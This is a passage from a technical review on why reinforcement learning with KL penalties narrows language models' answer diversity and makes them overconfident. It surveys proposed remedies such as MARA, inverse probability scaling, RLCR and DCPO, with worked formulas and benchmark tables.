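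$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Statisticians call the kind of reweighting that produces $\pi^*$ exponential tilting.

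The formula is older than the paper. GX-Chen and colleagues use it to compare two answers, $a$ and $b$, in which case $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

### Small differences in reward

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The table shows how the ideal model divides its probability between them.

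| $\beta$ | Odds in favour of the better answer | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% / 48% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% / 27% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% / 0.7% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 100% / practically 0% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. If the rewards come from a reward model, a difference of 0.1 between two answers may be little more than noise, but at this $\beta$ the optimal model would still almost always prefer the higher-reward answer. A large $\beta$ avoids this but leaves too much probability on bad answers. With $\beta = 1$, the best answer would be only 2.7 times as probable as an answer with a reward of 0 that was equally likely before training, so the model would often give bad answers.

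The same formula gives the factor of 58 in the earlier DPO example, where the raters' preferences imply a reward difference of about 0.405 and $\beta$ is 0.1.

Even with a KL penalty, which is meant to prevent collapse, the optimum can give some answers negligible probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The proof is sound, but it shows only that the probabilities are above zero. If the odds against the second answer are 148 to 1, a user who draws 16 samples has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and at 10⁴³ to 1 nobody will ever see it.

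A stronger KL penalty helps preserve variety. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the variety of its paths kept falling even after every training answer was correct. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but sometimes lowered accuracy.

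### Equal rewards and the choice of starting model

In RLVR, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. The exponential factor is then 1 for any two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. Suppose that model gives one correct program a probability of 49.5%, another 0.5%, and wrong programs the remaining 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the correct programs about 99% and 1%. Both probabilities have about doubled, but the odds between them are still 99 to 1, and changing $\beta$ doesn't affect those odds.

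Neither correct program has lost probability, so this isn't narrowing relative to the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues still regard it as collapse, because by their standard every high-reward answer should have high probability. If the base model is the reference, this optimum could satisfy a developer who only wants to keep the base model's range of answers.

The reference model usually isn't the base model, because reinforcement learning normally starts after SFT and often DPO. If the base model divided its probability 60/40 between two correct programs and SFT changed this to 99/1, the penalty would preserve the 99/1 split, whereas the target would be 60/40 if reinforcement learning started from the base model. The formula therefore implies that the starting model can matter even when the rewards and the algorithm are the same.

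### How a calibrated model becomes overconfident

The same formula also affects calibration, although GX-Chen and colleagues study only diversity. If answer A is right for 70% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and B is right for the other 30%, a calibrated model gives A and B those probabilities. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Because the model can't distinguish the questions, it has to use the same probabilities for all of them, and only the average rewards matter. These are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds at the optimum are

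$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.1} \approx 2.33 \times 54.6 \approx 127$$

so A's probability rises to 99%. A is still right only 70% of the time, which makes the model overconfident by 29 percentage points. Its sampled answers have improved, from 58% correct to almost 70%, because it now gives the better answer nearly every time. Meanwhile the expected log loss has risen from 0.61 to 1.46.

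A stronger penalty reduces the error without removing it. Even with $\beta = 1$, A ends at 78%. If the model had begun at 50/50, a $\beta$ of about 0.47 would happen to give the correct 70/30 split, but questions on which A is right 90% of the time would need about 0.36, so no single $\beta$ calibrates the model on both groups. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve the calibration of an underconfident model, but nothing in the objective stops the model from becoming overconfident.

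### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the optimum differently in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule combines a prior, the probability of each answer before some evidence $e$ arrives, with the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the answer is right:

$$p(y \mid e) \propto p(y)\,p(e \mid y)$$

Bayes' rule is the tilting formula with the reference model as the prior, $\beta = 1$ and the reward equal to the log-likelihood of the evidence $e$, $R(y) = \ln p(e \mid y)$. Under those conditions, training moves the model towards the posterior distribution, and the narrowing is justified because the evidence favours some answers over others.

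With any other $\beta$, the optimum raises the likelihood to the power $1/\beta$. If two answers are equally likely at first and the evidence is twice as probable under one of them, the Bayesian posterior odds are 2 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, as if there were ten independent pieces of equally strong evidence.

The overconfidence example fails the other condition, because a reward of 1 or 0 isn't a log-likelihood. Average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 with $\beta = 0.1$ have the same effect as evidence favouring A by 55 to 1, even though the model was already calibrated and learned nothing new about which questions had A as their answer. A KL-penalised optimum is a sensible statement of uncertainty when the conditions for the Bayesian reading hold, but ordinary correctness rewards don't generally meet them.

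### Reversing the KL penalty

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the reverse KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is the forward KL. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering, so switching to the forward KL seems like an obvious way to keep probability from concentrating.

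That intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. If a single bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two peaks, minimizing the reverse KL puts it on one peak and minimizing the forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks can match the target exactly in either case. What matters then is the target, and with a forward KL penalty it becomes

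$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies both formulas to the earlier examples.

| Example | Reverse KL (usual) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards 1.0 and 0.9, start 50/50, $\beta = 0.02$ | 99.3 / 0.7 | 91 / 9 |
| The same with $\beta = 0.001$ | 100 / practically 0 | 99.5 / 0.5 |
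| Equal rewards, start 99/1 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 1 |
| A right 70% and B 30% of the time, start 70/30, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99 / 1 | 94 / 6 |

When $\beta$ is small, the forward penalty leaves far more probability on slightly worse answers than the reverse penalty does, although the same $\beta$ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. The forward penalty doesn't help a rare correct answer that has the same reward as a common one, and the calibrated model still becomes overconfident. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that replacing the usual KL penalty is a neglected way to reduce diversity collapse in RLVR. The calculations are consistent with some benefit from reversing the penalty, but not with that change alone solving the problem completely.

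An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, flattens the reference distribution. If the bonus has the same weight as the KL penalty, the optimum uses the square root of each reference probability, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1. But the flattening applies everywhere, so it also makes nonsense more likely relative to sensible text, and small differences in reward still have exponential effects.

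### Changing the rewards instead

The ratio formula also shows what a rare answer needs in order to catch up. With odds of 99 to 1 against it and $\beta = 0.02$, its reward must be higher by $0.02 \times \ln 99$, or about 0.092. GX-Chen and colleagues build this into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA):

1. The model generates a batch of answers, and the software computes their rewards.
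2. Among the answers above a chosen reward threshold, it selects the one that the reference model finds most probable. This is the anchor, $z$.
3. It replaces the reward of every answer above the threshold with $R(z) + \beta\,[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ and leaves the other rewards alone.
4. Training continues as usual with the new rewards.

Inserting the new reward into the tilting formula cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every answer above the threshold has the same probability at the optimum. In the example, the rare answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.092, and the 99/1 split becomes 50/50.

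In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the runs with ordinary training ended up giving only one of the numbers. Many of the MARA runs gave both numbers almost equally often, in the correct format.

A test on open-ended requests gave less clear results. The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with one reward model, then scored its answers to other prompts with a different one. They counted distinct answers by grouping responses that serve the same purpose, and measured semantic diversity using embeddings. In the table, RLOO is the standard algorithm, which MARA modifies.

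| Model | Quality score | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved quality, and the forward KL version also gave more distinct answers. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the difference between 3.88 and 4.14 could be due to chance. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that the model had before training. In drug design, MARA found between 4% and 13% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, but the molecules' broader structural variety was about the same.

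MARA's target also differs from the base model's distribution. In a survey simulation where all three replies count as good, the target would be a third each rather than 60/30/10. Because MARA equalizes the probabilities of complete strings, an answer with ten acceptable wordings would receive ten times the probability of an answer with one. MARA also doesn't reduce overconfidence. If each question has a single correct string, that string is its own anchor, so its reward doesn't change and the calibrated 70/30 model still ends at 99/1.

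### What training does before it reaches the optimum

In the random-integer experiment, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but not all did. The optimum can't explain the exceptions, because with equal rewards it always keeps the starting model's preference. Any run that settled on 2 must have done so because of the training process.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way this process can favour some answers. They analyse an idealized model with a separate adjustable score for each answer and no KL penalty. During training, the odds between answers $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

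$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the amount by which the reward for $i$ exceeds the current average. Two correct answers have the same $a$, but the more probable one appears in more samples and receives more reinforcement. Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and wrong answers have the other 50%. Solving the equation for this case, with the wrong answers treated as one, gives the following path.

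| Total accuracy | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 13 to 1 |

With a KL penalty, the only optimum keeps the original odds between equally rewarded answers, so it would have kept the odds here at 1.5 to 1. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty can only oppose it, which is too strong for such answers because their equation omits the penalty. The equation is still relevant to training without a penalty, as in Olmo 3. There the objective has the same value however a model divides its probability among equally good answers, so the division depends on the path that training takes.

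Random sampling also reduces diversity. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that an ideal update preserves the ratios between correct answers, but a real update, based on a limited number of samples, disturbs them. If a 50/50 split moves to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance, the average is still 50/50, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. The next update starts from the new split, so the drops in entropy accumulate. To test this, they trained models on self-generated samples, giving every answer the same reward. Entropy tended to fall over time, even when the reward was −1 and training pushed down the probability of the most frequent answers.

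Training can also stop far short of the optimum. No practical run will reach odds of 10⁴³ to 1, and the model never earns a reward for an answer it never samples. The tilting formula therefore shows which way the objective pushes the probabilities, but it predicts their final values poorly.

### Other ways to aim at a distribution

Sinha and colleagues counter the advantage of frequent answers by dividing each reward by the answer's share of the samples, a method they call inverse probability scaling (IPS). If 12 of 16 samples give one correct answer and three give a different correct answer, the reward per sample rises from 1 to 1.33 for the first and 5.33 for the second, so each answer receives a total reward of 16. In the ideal case, training ends with probabilities proportional to the original rewards.

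They combined IPS with GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have many valid solutions. The table shows the share of valid solutions that appeared in samples from each trained model.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with IPS | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

All the models were trained with a KL penalty, so these results are fairly strong evidence that a penalty alone can leave most valid solutions unexplored. The gain from IPS varies with the settings. On causal graphs, IPS found between 17.6% and 43.9% of the solutions, depending on the number of samples and the limit on how far a reward could grow.

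In theory, IPS would also fix the overconfidence example. Dividing by the probability changes the average update from $\sum_i r_i \nabla p_i$ to $\sum_i r_i \nabla \ln p_i$. If only the right answer earns a reward, the new update is the one for log loss, a proper scoring rule, and the 70/30 model stays at 70/30. Combining IPS with standard GRPO removes this property. GRPO subtracts the average reward in each group of samples and divides by the standard deviation. When a question has one correct answer, IPS multiplies all the nonzero rewards by the same number, which the division cancels, so the method trains in the same way as ordinary GRPO. Sinha and colleagues evaluated coverage of valid solutions but not calibration.

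*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, DMPO sets target probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ controls the spread. The added loss penalises the squared difference between these targets and the model's relative probabilities for the same answers. On difficult optimization problems, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference solver's level, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

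These results show better solutions but not greater variety, and the DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model. The loss also compares average log-probabilities per token, so it can miss large differences between whole answers. If these averages differ by 0.05 for two 100-token answers, DMPO treats the answers as nearly equal, but the model is $e^5$, or about 148, times more likely to produce one than the other.

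The conditional KL penalty from Huang, Yan and colleagues is the most direct way for a developer to keep the starting model's distribution. An ordinary KL penalty penalises every change, including the transfer of probability from wrong answers to right ones. The conditional version compares only the correct answers. It calculates how much each one's log-probability has changed from the starting model, subtracts the average change among correct answers, and penalises the remainder, so there is no penalty if all the correct answers become twice as likely.

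In tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with mathematics problems, a conditional penalty preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty and reached higher accuracy. The tests measured variety by the entropy of whole solutions, which includes differences in wording. Unlike MARA and IPS, the conditional penalty does not tend to equalize the probabilities of correct answers, so a base model that splits 60/40 between two correct answers would keep that split. But when each question has only one correct answer, there are no such ratios to preserve, and the penalty does not prevent overconfidence.

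## Reasoning models: overconfidence after reinforcement learning and ways to repair it

The 70/30 example showed that, at an ideal optimum, a reward for correct answers can make a calibrated model overconfident. Measurements on reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, are more mixed. RLVR tends to raise both confidence and accuracy, so ECE can fall even as confidence becomes less useful for spotting errors.

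### What RLVR does to confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. They tested it on five problem sets, including MATH-500 and the much harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They measured its confidence both from token probabilities and from a number the model wrote after its answer. The table gives averages over the five sets.

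| Model | Confidence read from | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B at the start | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B at the start | Stated number | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | Stated number | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Accuracy rose by about 11 points and ECE fell by about 6 points on both measures. In a model that is overconfident throughout, the accuracy gain alone would have cut ECE by about 11 points, so confidence probably rose too. Ma and colleagues observed this directly during training, as average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The clearest damage is the fall in AUROC. After GRPO, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

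The evidence that overconfidence itself got worse is weaker. Ma and colleagues measure it with a separate score that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. After GRPO, this score rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when confidence came from token probabilities, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when the model stated its confidence as a number. By the paper's definition, the score can't exceed ECE. The token-based score after GRPO is well above the ECE of 0.248, so the calculation must differ from the definition.

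The token measure is also hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a 1,000-token solution to reach 0.88, the typical token would need a probability of 0.99987. The reported figures are therefore more likely to be some kind of per-token average. Such an average measures how predictable the text is, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match the chance that the answer is right.

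### How this fits with calibrated base models

The model that Ma and colleagues label "Base" is the finished Qwen3-8B assistant with its long reasoning mode switched off. Its high starting ECE therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that base models, in the usual sense, are well calibrated. Their other starting models, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were also post-trained, so the experiment measures what more reinforcement learning does to already post-trained models.

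The questions also differed. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly and underconfident when they used a chain of thought. Qwen3-8B worked through competition problems before answering. Its token-based ECE ranged from 0.075 on MATH-500, where it got 85% right, to 0.486 on AIME 2025, where it got 20% right. Its confidence evidently fell much more slowly than its accuracy as the problems got harder.

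Even for a true base model, measured calibration depends on how confidence is measured. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer and state its confidence. Its ECE was 0.53 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Nakkiran and colleagues had instead measured how often sampled answers agreed. Pretraining should calibrate that agreement rate, but it does much less to train a model to write a number that matches its own accuracy, because few documents contain such numbers.

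Reading token probabilities after the reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. In the model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLVR, the average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so when it copies that answer into the answer field, it assigns the tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

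### Adding a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). After its answer, the model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1.0 earns 0.20. Under the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, both earn 0.60, so the model has no reason to prefer the accurate number.

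One might worry that the model could earn more by choosing questions of confidence it can easily get right, for example by giving an absurd answer and saying it is 0% sure. With the Brier score alone, this would work, because a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence has no error at all. The correctness term prevents it. An answer that is right with probability $p$, accompanied by the true confidence, earns

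$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties in general, and note that the log loss can't simply replace the Brier score. With log loss, an honest answer at 60% earns $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

To test the method, they trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, without a KL penalty. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to detect that information was missing. They also tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

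| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with that error rate would get exactly the same scores if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. On the other datasets, the error rate, ECE and Brier score were also equal, at 0.46. RLVR seems to have made the model's stated confidence almost meaningless, even though ECE on HotpotQA improved.

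RLCR almost eliminated calibration error within its training domain but lowered accuracy by one point. Outside that domain, ECE was about half that of the base model but still 0.21, too high for a developer to rely on a stated confidence of 90%. Results were similar after training on mathematics. ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR, compared with 0.26 with RLVR, and on other subjects it was 0.25, compared with 0.49.

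Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Prompting the RLVR model for the analysis only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate classifier that predicted whether the RLVR model was right did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, but it required training and running a second model of the same size.

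The remaining errors also show up when the model gives several incompatible answers to one question. Since at most one of them can be right, their confidences should add up to no more than 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other datasets. A user who resampled an unfamiliar question could therefore still see two contradictory answers, each with high confidence.

A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence scores are coarse. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that stated confidences can collapse onto a few scores, such as 0.8 or 0.9. A developer who wants to show users only the most reliable answers needs finer distinctions near the top of the scale, so the paper adds rewards for using varied scores. However, such a reward isn't a proper scoring rule, and on equally hard questions it would encourage the model to report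 differences in confidence that aren't justified.

### Separating the two rewards

Ma and colleagues argue that combining correctness and calibration in one reward makes them interfere. Let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to a response, $c$ its average over responses to a question, and $\ell$ the calibration loss. They calculate how far the direction that improves accuracy agrees with the direction that improves calibration, and obtain

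$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,\phi)$$

In an overconfident model, $\ell$ rises with $c$. If correct responses also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the whole expression is negative, so the two directions conflict.

Suppose a model is right on half of its responses, with confidence 0.9, and wrong on the other half, with confidence 0.7. Its average confidence is 0.80 but its accuracy is 50%, so calibration seems to require lower confidence. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, however, average confidence rises to 0.82, which is the conflict in the proof.

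But the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.22. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats accuracy as fixed, although training changes it. If the confidence attached to each response stays the same, moving a share of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by that whole share but raises average confidence by only a fraction of it. This can't widen the gap in an overconfident model. The result therefore doesn't prove that accuracy and calibration are fundamentally opposed.

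Interference is still possible in practice, because under RLCR a right response receives only $2q$ more reward than a wrong one that states the same confidence $q$. The difference is 1.8 at $q=0.9$ but only 0.2 at $q=0.1$. Good reasoning on a hard problem may therefore receive little credit because the model reasonably stated a low confidence. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, which cancels this effect when every response states the same confidence, but not when the stated confidences vary.

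The method that Ma and colleagues propose, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives the two parts of a response separate rewards:

1. The model writes eight responses to a problem, each consisting of reasoning, an answer and a confidence.
2. The tokens of the reasoning and answer earn a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.
3. The confidence tokens lose reward in proportion to the distance between the stated number and a target. The target is halfway between the correctness of that response and the share of the eight responses that are right.
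4. The software standardizes each reward within the group and applies it only to its own tokens.

If six of the eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Using the group's success rate makes the target less noisy than using only 1 or 0.

The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, again averaged over the five mathematics sets and using stated confidence.

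| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was hardly better calibrated than RLCR, but it was 4.3 points more accurate and matched the 60.4% that GRPO reached when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence. The averages over the five sets show the same pattern on Qwen3-14B, where DCPO had an ECE of 0.135 and an accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 0.140 and 59.8% for RLCR. The last row of the table is good evidence that separating the rewards helps in practice, whether or not the proof holds. The most dramatic comparison, in which RLCR lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%, is less reliable because that exam has only 30 problems and the difference amounts to about two of them.

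DCPO's theoretical guarantee assumes a proper scoring rule, but its confidence reward uses absolute distance, which isn't proper. A model that is right on 75% of its attempts and can't tell which does best by stating the more common target, 0.875, instead of 0.75. Below 50% accuracy, the reward encourages underconfidence. Using squared distance instead would remove this bias, because the targets average 0.75 in the example, but Ma and colleagues don't report such a test. They also tested each model only in the field it was trained for, either mathematics or programming, so it is unclear whether DCPO transfers better than RLCR.

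### Repairing confidence after reinforcement learning

Both methods change the reinforcement learning itself, so they don't help a developer who already has a finished model. *Know When You're Wrong* addresses that case with an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. SFT cut the model's ECE to 0.034, compared with 0.135 after more GRPO.

The experimenters sorted the TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by the probability the model gave to "Yes" when judging its own answer. Each cell gives the average confidence, then the share of answers that were right.

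| Group, from lowest confidence | At the start | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 98% / 34% | 31% / 23% | 0% / 30% |
| 5th | 100% / 45% | 46% / 44% | 1% / 44% |
| 6th | 100% / 59% | 64% / 64% | 96% / 67% |
| 8th | 100% / 82% | 86% / 91% | 100% / 89% |

Before SFT, the model was practically certain of answers that were right less than half the time. After SFT, the more confident it was in an answer, the more often that answer was right. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 while accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, so better answers can't explain the improvement in calibration.

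After GRPO, the model's confidence jumped from about 0 to nearly 1 as accuracy passed 50%. The reward encouraged this jump. The training data included questions about whether a given answer was correct, and the model earned one point for each correct "Yes" or "No". If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, always saying "Yes" earns 0.60 points on average, while saying "Yes" 60% of the time earns 0.52. SFT used the same kind of question, but with the log loss, which is lowest on average when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%.

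The experiment is therefore direct evidence that a model with extreme confidence levels can learn intermediate ones, at least on familiar kinds of questions. Unlike in BaseCal, no base model supplied a corrected score, so the model must have kept enough information to tell likely errors from likely successes.

Accuracy depended on the source of the training examples. SFT on the original GSM8K solutions reduced the model's accuracy on that dataset from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on correct solutions sampled from the model itself raised it to 94.6%. Damani and colleagues saw a similar loss when they added a short SFT stage before RLCR, using only 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the SFT stage.

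A model's own confidence is a less dependable training signal than correctness. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) generated ten reasoning paths per question and, without needing labels, trained the model to prefer those with the most confident answers. On GSM8K, the accuracy of a version of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 53.7% to 58.6%, but its ECE fell only from 42.9% to 41.9%.

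The method did reduce the ECE of Gemma 2 2B on ARC Easy, a set of elementary science questions, from 16.1% to 5.1%. The model was already right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 points of the original ECE. Because the model was mostly underconfident, rewarding confidence improved its calibration. The same reward would also have raised the confidence of an overconfident model.

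Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, take the opposite approach for models that preference tuning has made overconfident. They continue SFT with a loss that also makes the model spread its probability more widely on unlabelled questions. They report good calibration, particularly on datasets outside the training domain, where a fitted temperature often fails. But spreading probability helps only if the model is overconfident, and there is no way to tell from unlabelled questions when it has been spread widely enough, so the stopping point depends on the SFT loss and the choice of settings.

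### Before, during and after the reasoning

Before a model starts reasoning, developers can use its confidence to send problems to a larger model when confidence is low. They can also use it during the reasoning to stop an attempt that is going badly, or afterwards to choose which of several answers to trust. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the best training method depends on when the developer reads the confidence.

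The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first was trained by SFT on correct solutions from a larger teacher model, and the second by reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. The third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few possible next tokens.

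| Model | Before reasoning, AUROC | After reasoning, vote of all attempts | After reasoning, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Li and colleagues rate on-policy distillation best and reinforcement learning worst when confidence is measured before the reasoning. But reinforcement learning's AUROC of 0.320 is well below chance, so the model was usually more confident on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. A developer who knew this could reverse the scores and get 0.680, slightly better than distillation. This fix would be fragile, because the first token of a solution may reflect little more than the model's habitual opening.

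SFT gave the largest gains on AIME when low-confidence attempts were stopped during reasoning. Cutting token use to 30% of the budget this way raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 18.8% to 26.9%. Distillation reached 26.5% from a slightly higher start and gained more than SFT on MATH-500, so SFT's advantage isn't consistent.

Filtering by confidence after the reasoning clearly helped only the reinforcement learning model. Its confidence was uninformative in the first part of a solution but separated right from wrong attempts once the model had chosen an approach. Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of each solution raised accuracy further, to 63.5% when the most confident 5% of attempts voted. In the distilled model, wrong solutions became more confident than right ones towards the end, so filtering made its answers worse.

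The confidence measure isn't a probability, so these results concern ranking rather than calibration. They also come from one starting model and cover only mathematics. Li and colleagues chose which part of each solution to use based on results on AIME 2024, one of the four test sets. Still, the results suggest that the confidence of RLVR models can be useful despite their poor calibration, since it was misleading before reasoning but the most helpful of the three afterwards.

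Developers who publish calibration figures for leading models would therefore need to specify how and when they measured confidence. The public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contain no such figures, although they did not check every system card published in 2026. The training experiments above used models with at most 14 billion weights, and without figures from developers it is hard to know how well the results apply to much larger models.

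### Calibrated confidence with narrow answers

RLCR calibrates the stated confidence but still favours a single answer. In the 70/30 example, with calibrated confidences, the expected reward is $0.7^2 = 0.49$ for A and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for B. The difference is 0.40, the same as under the ordinary reward, so with a KL penalty of the same strength the tilting formula again gives A 99% of the probability, although the model now states 70% confidence in it.

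That suits a question about a treaty's date, but not a survey simulation. The SFT repair in *Know When You're Wrong* probably has the same limit, because it trains the model partly on its own solutions, which gives it no new approaches to learn. However, the researchers didn't measure diversity.

A narrow range of answers can also be a drawback when only one answer is right. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which RLVR raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of many would. Its method spreads probability more evenly over correct responses. Like MARA, it addresses variety and leaves stated confidence to a separate reward.

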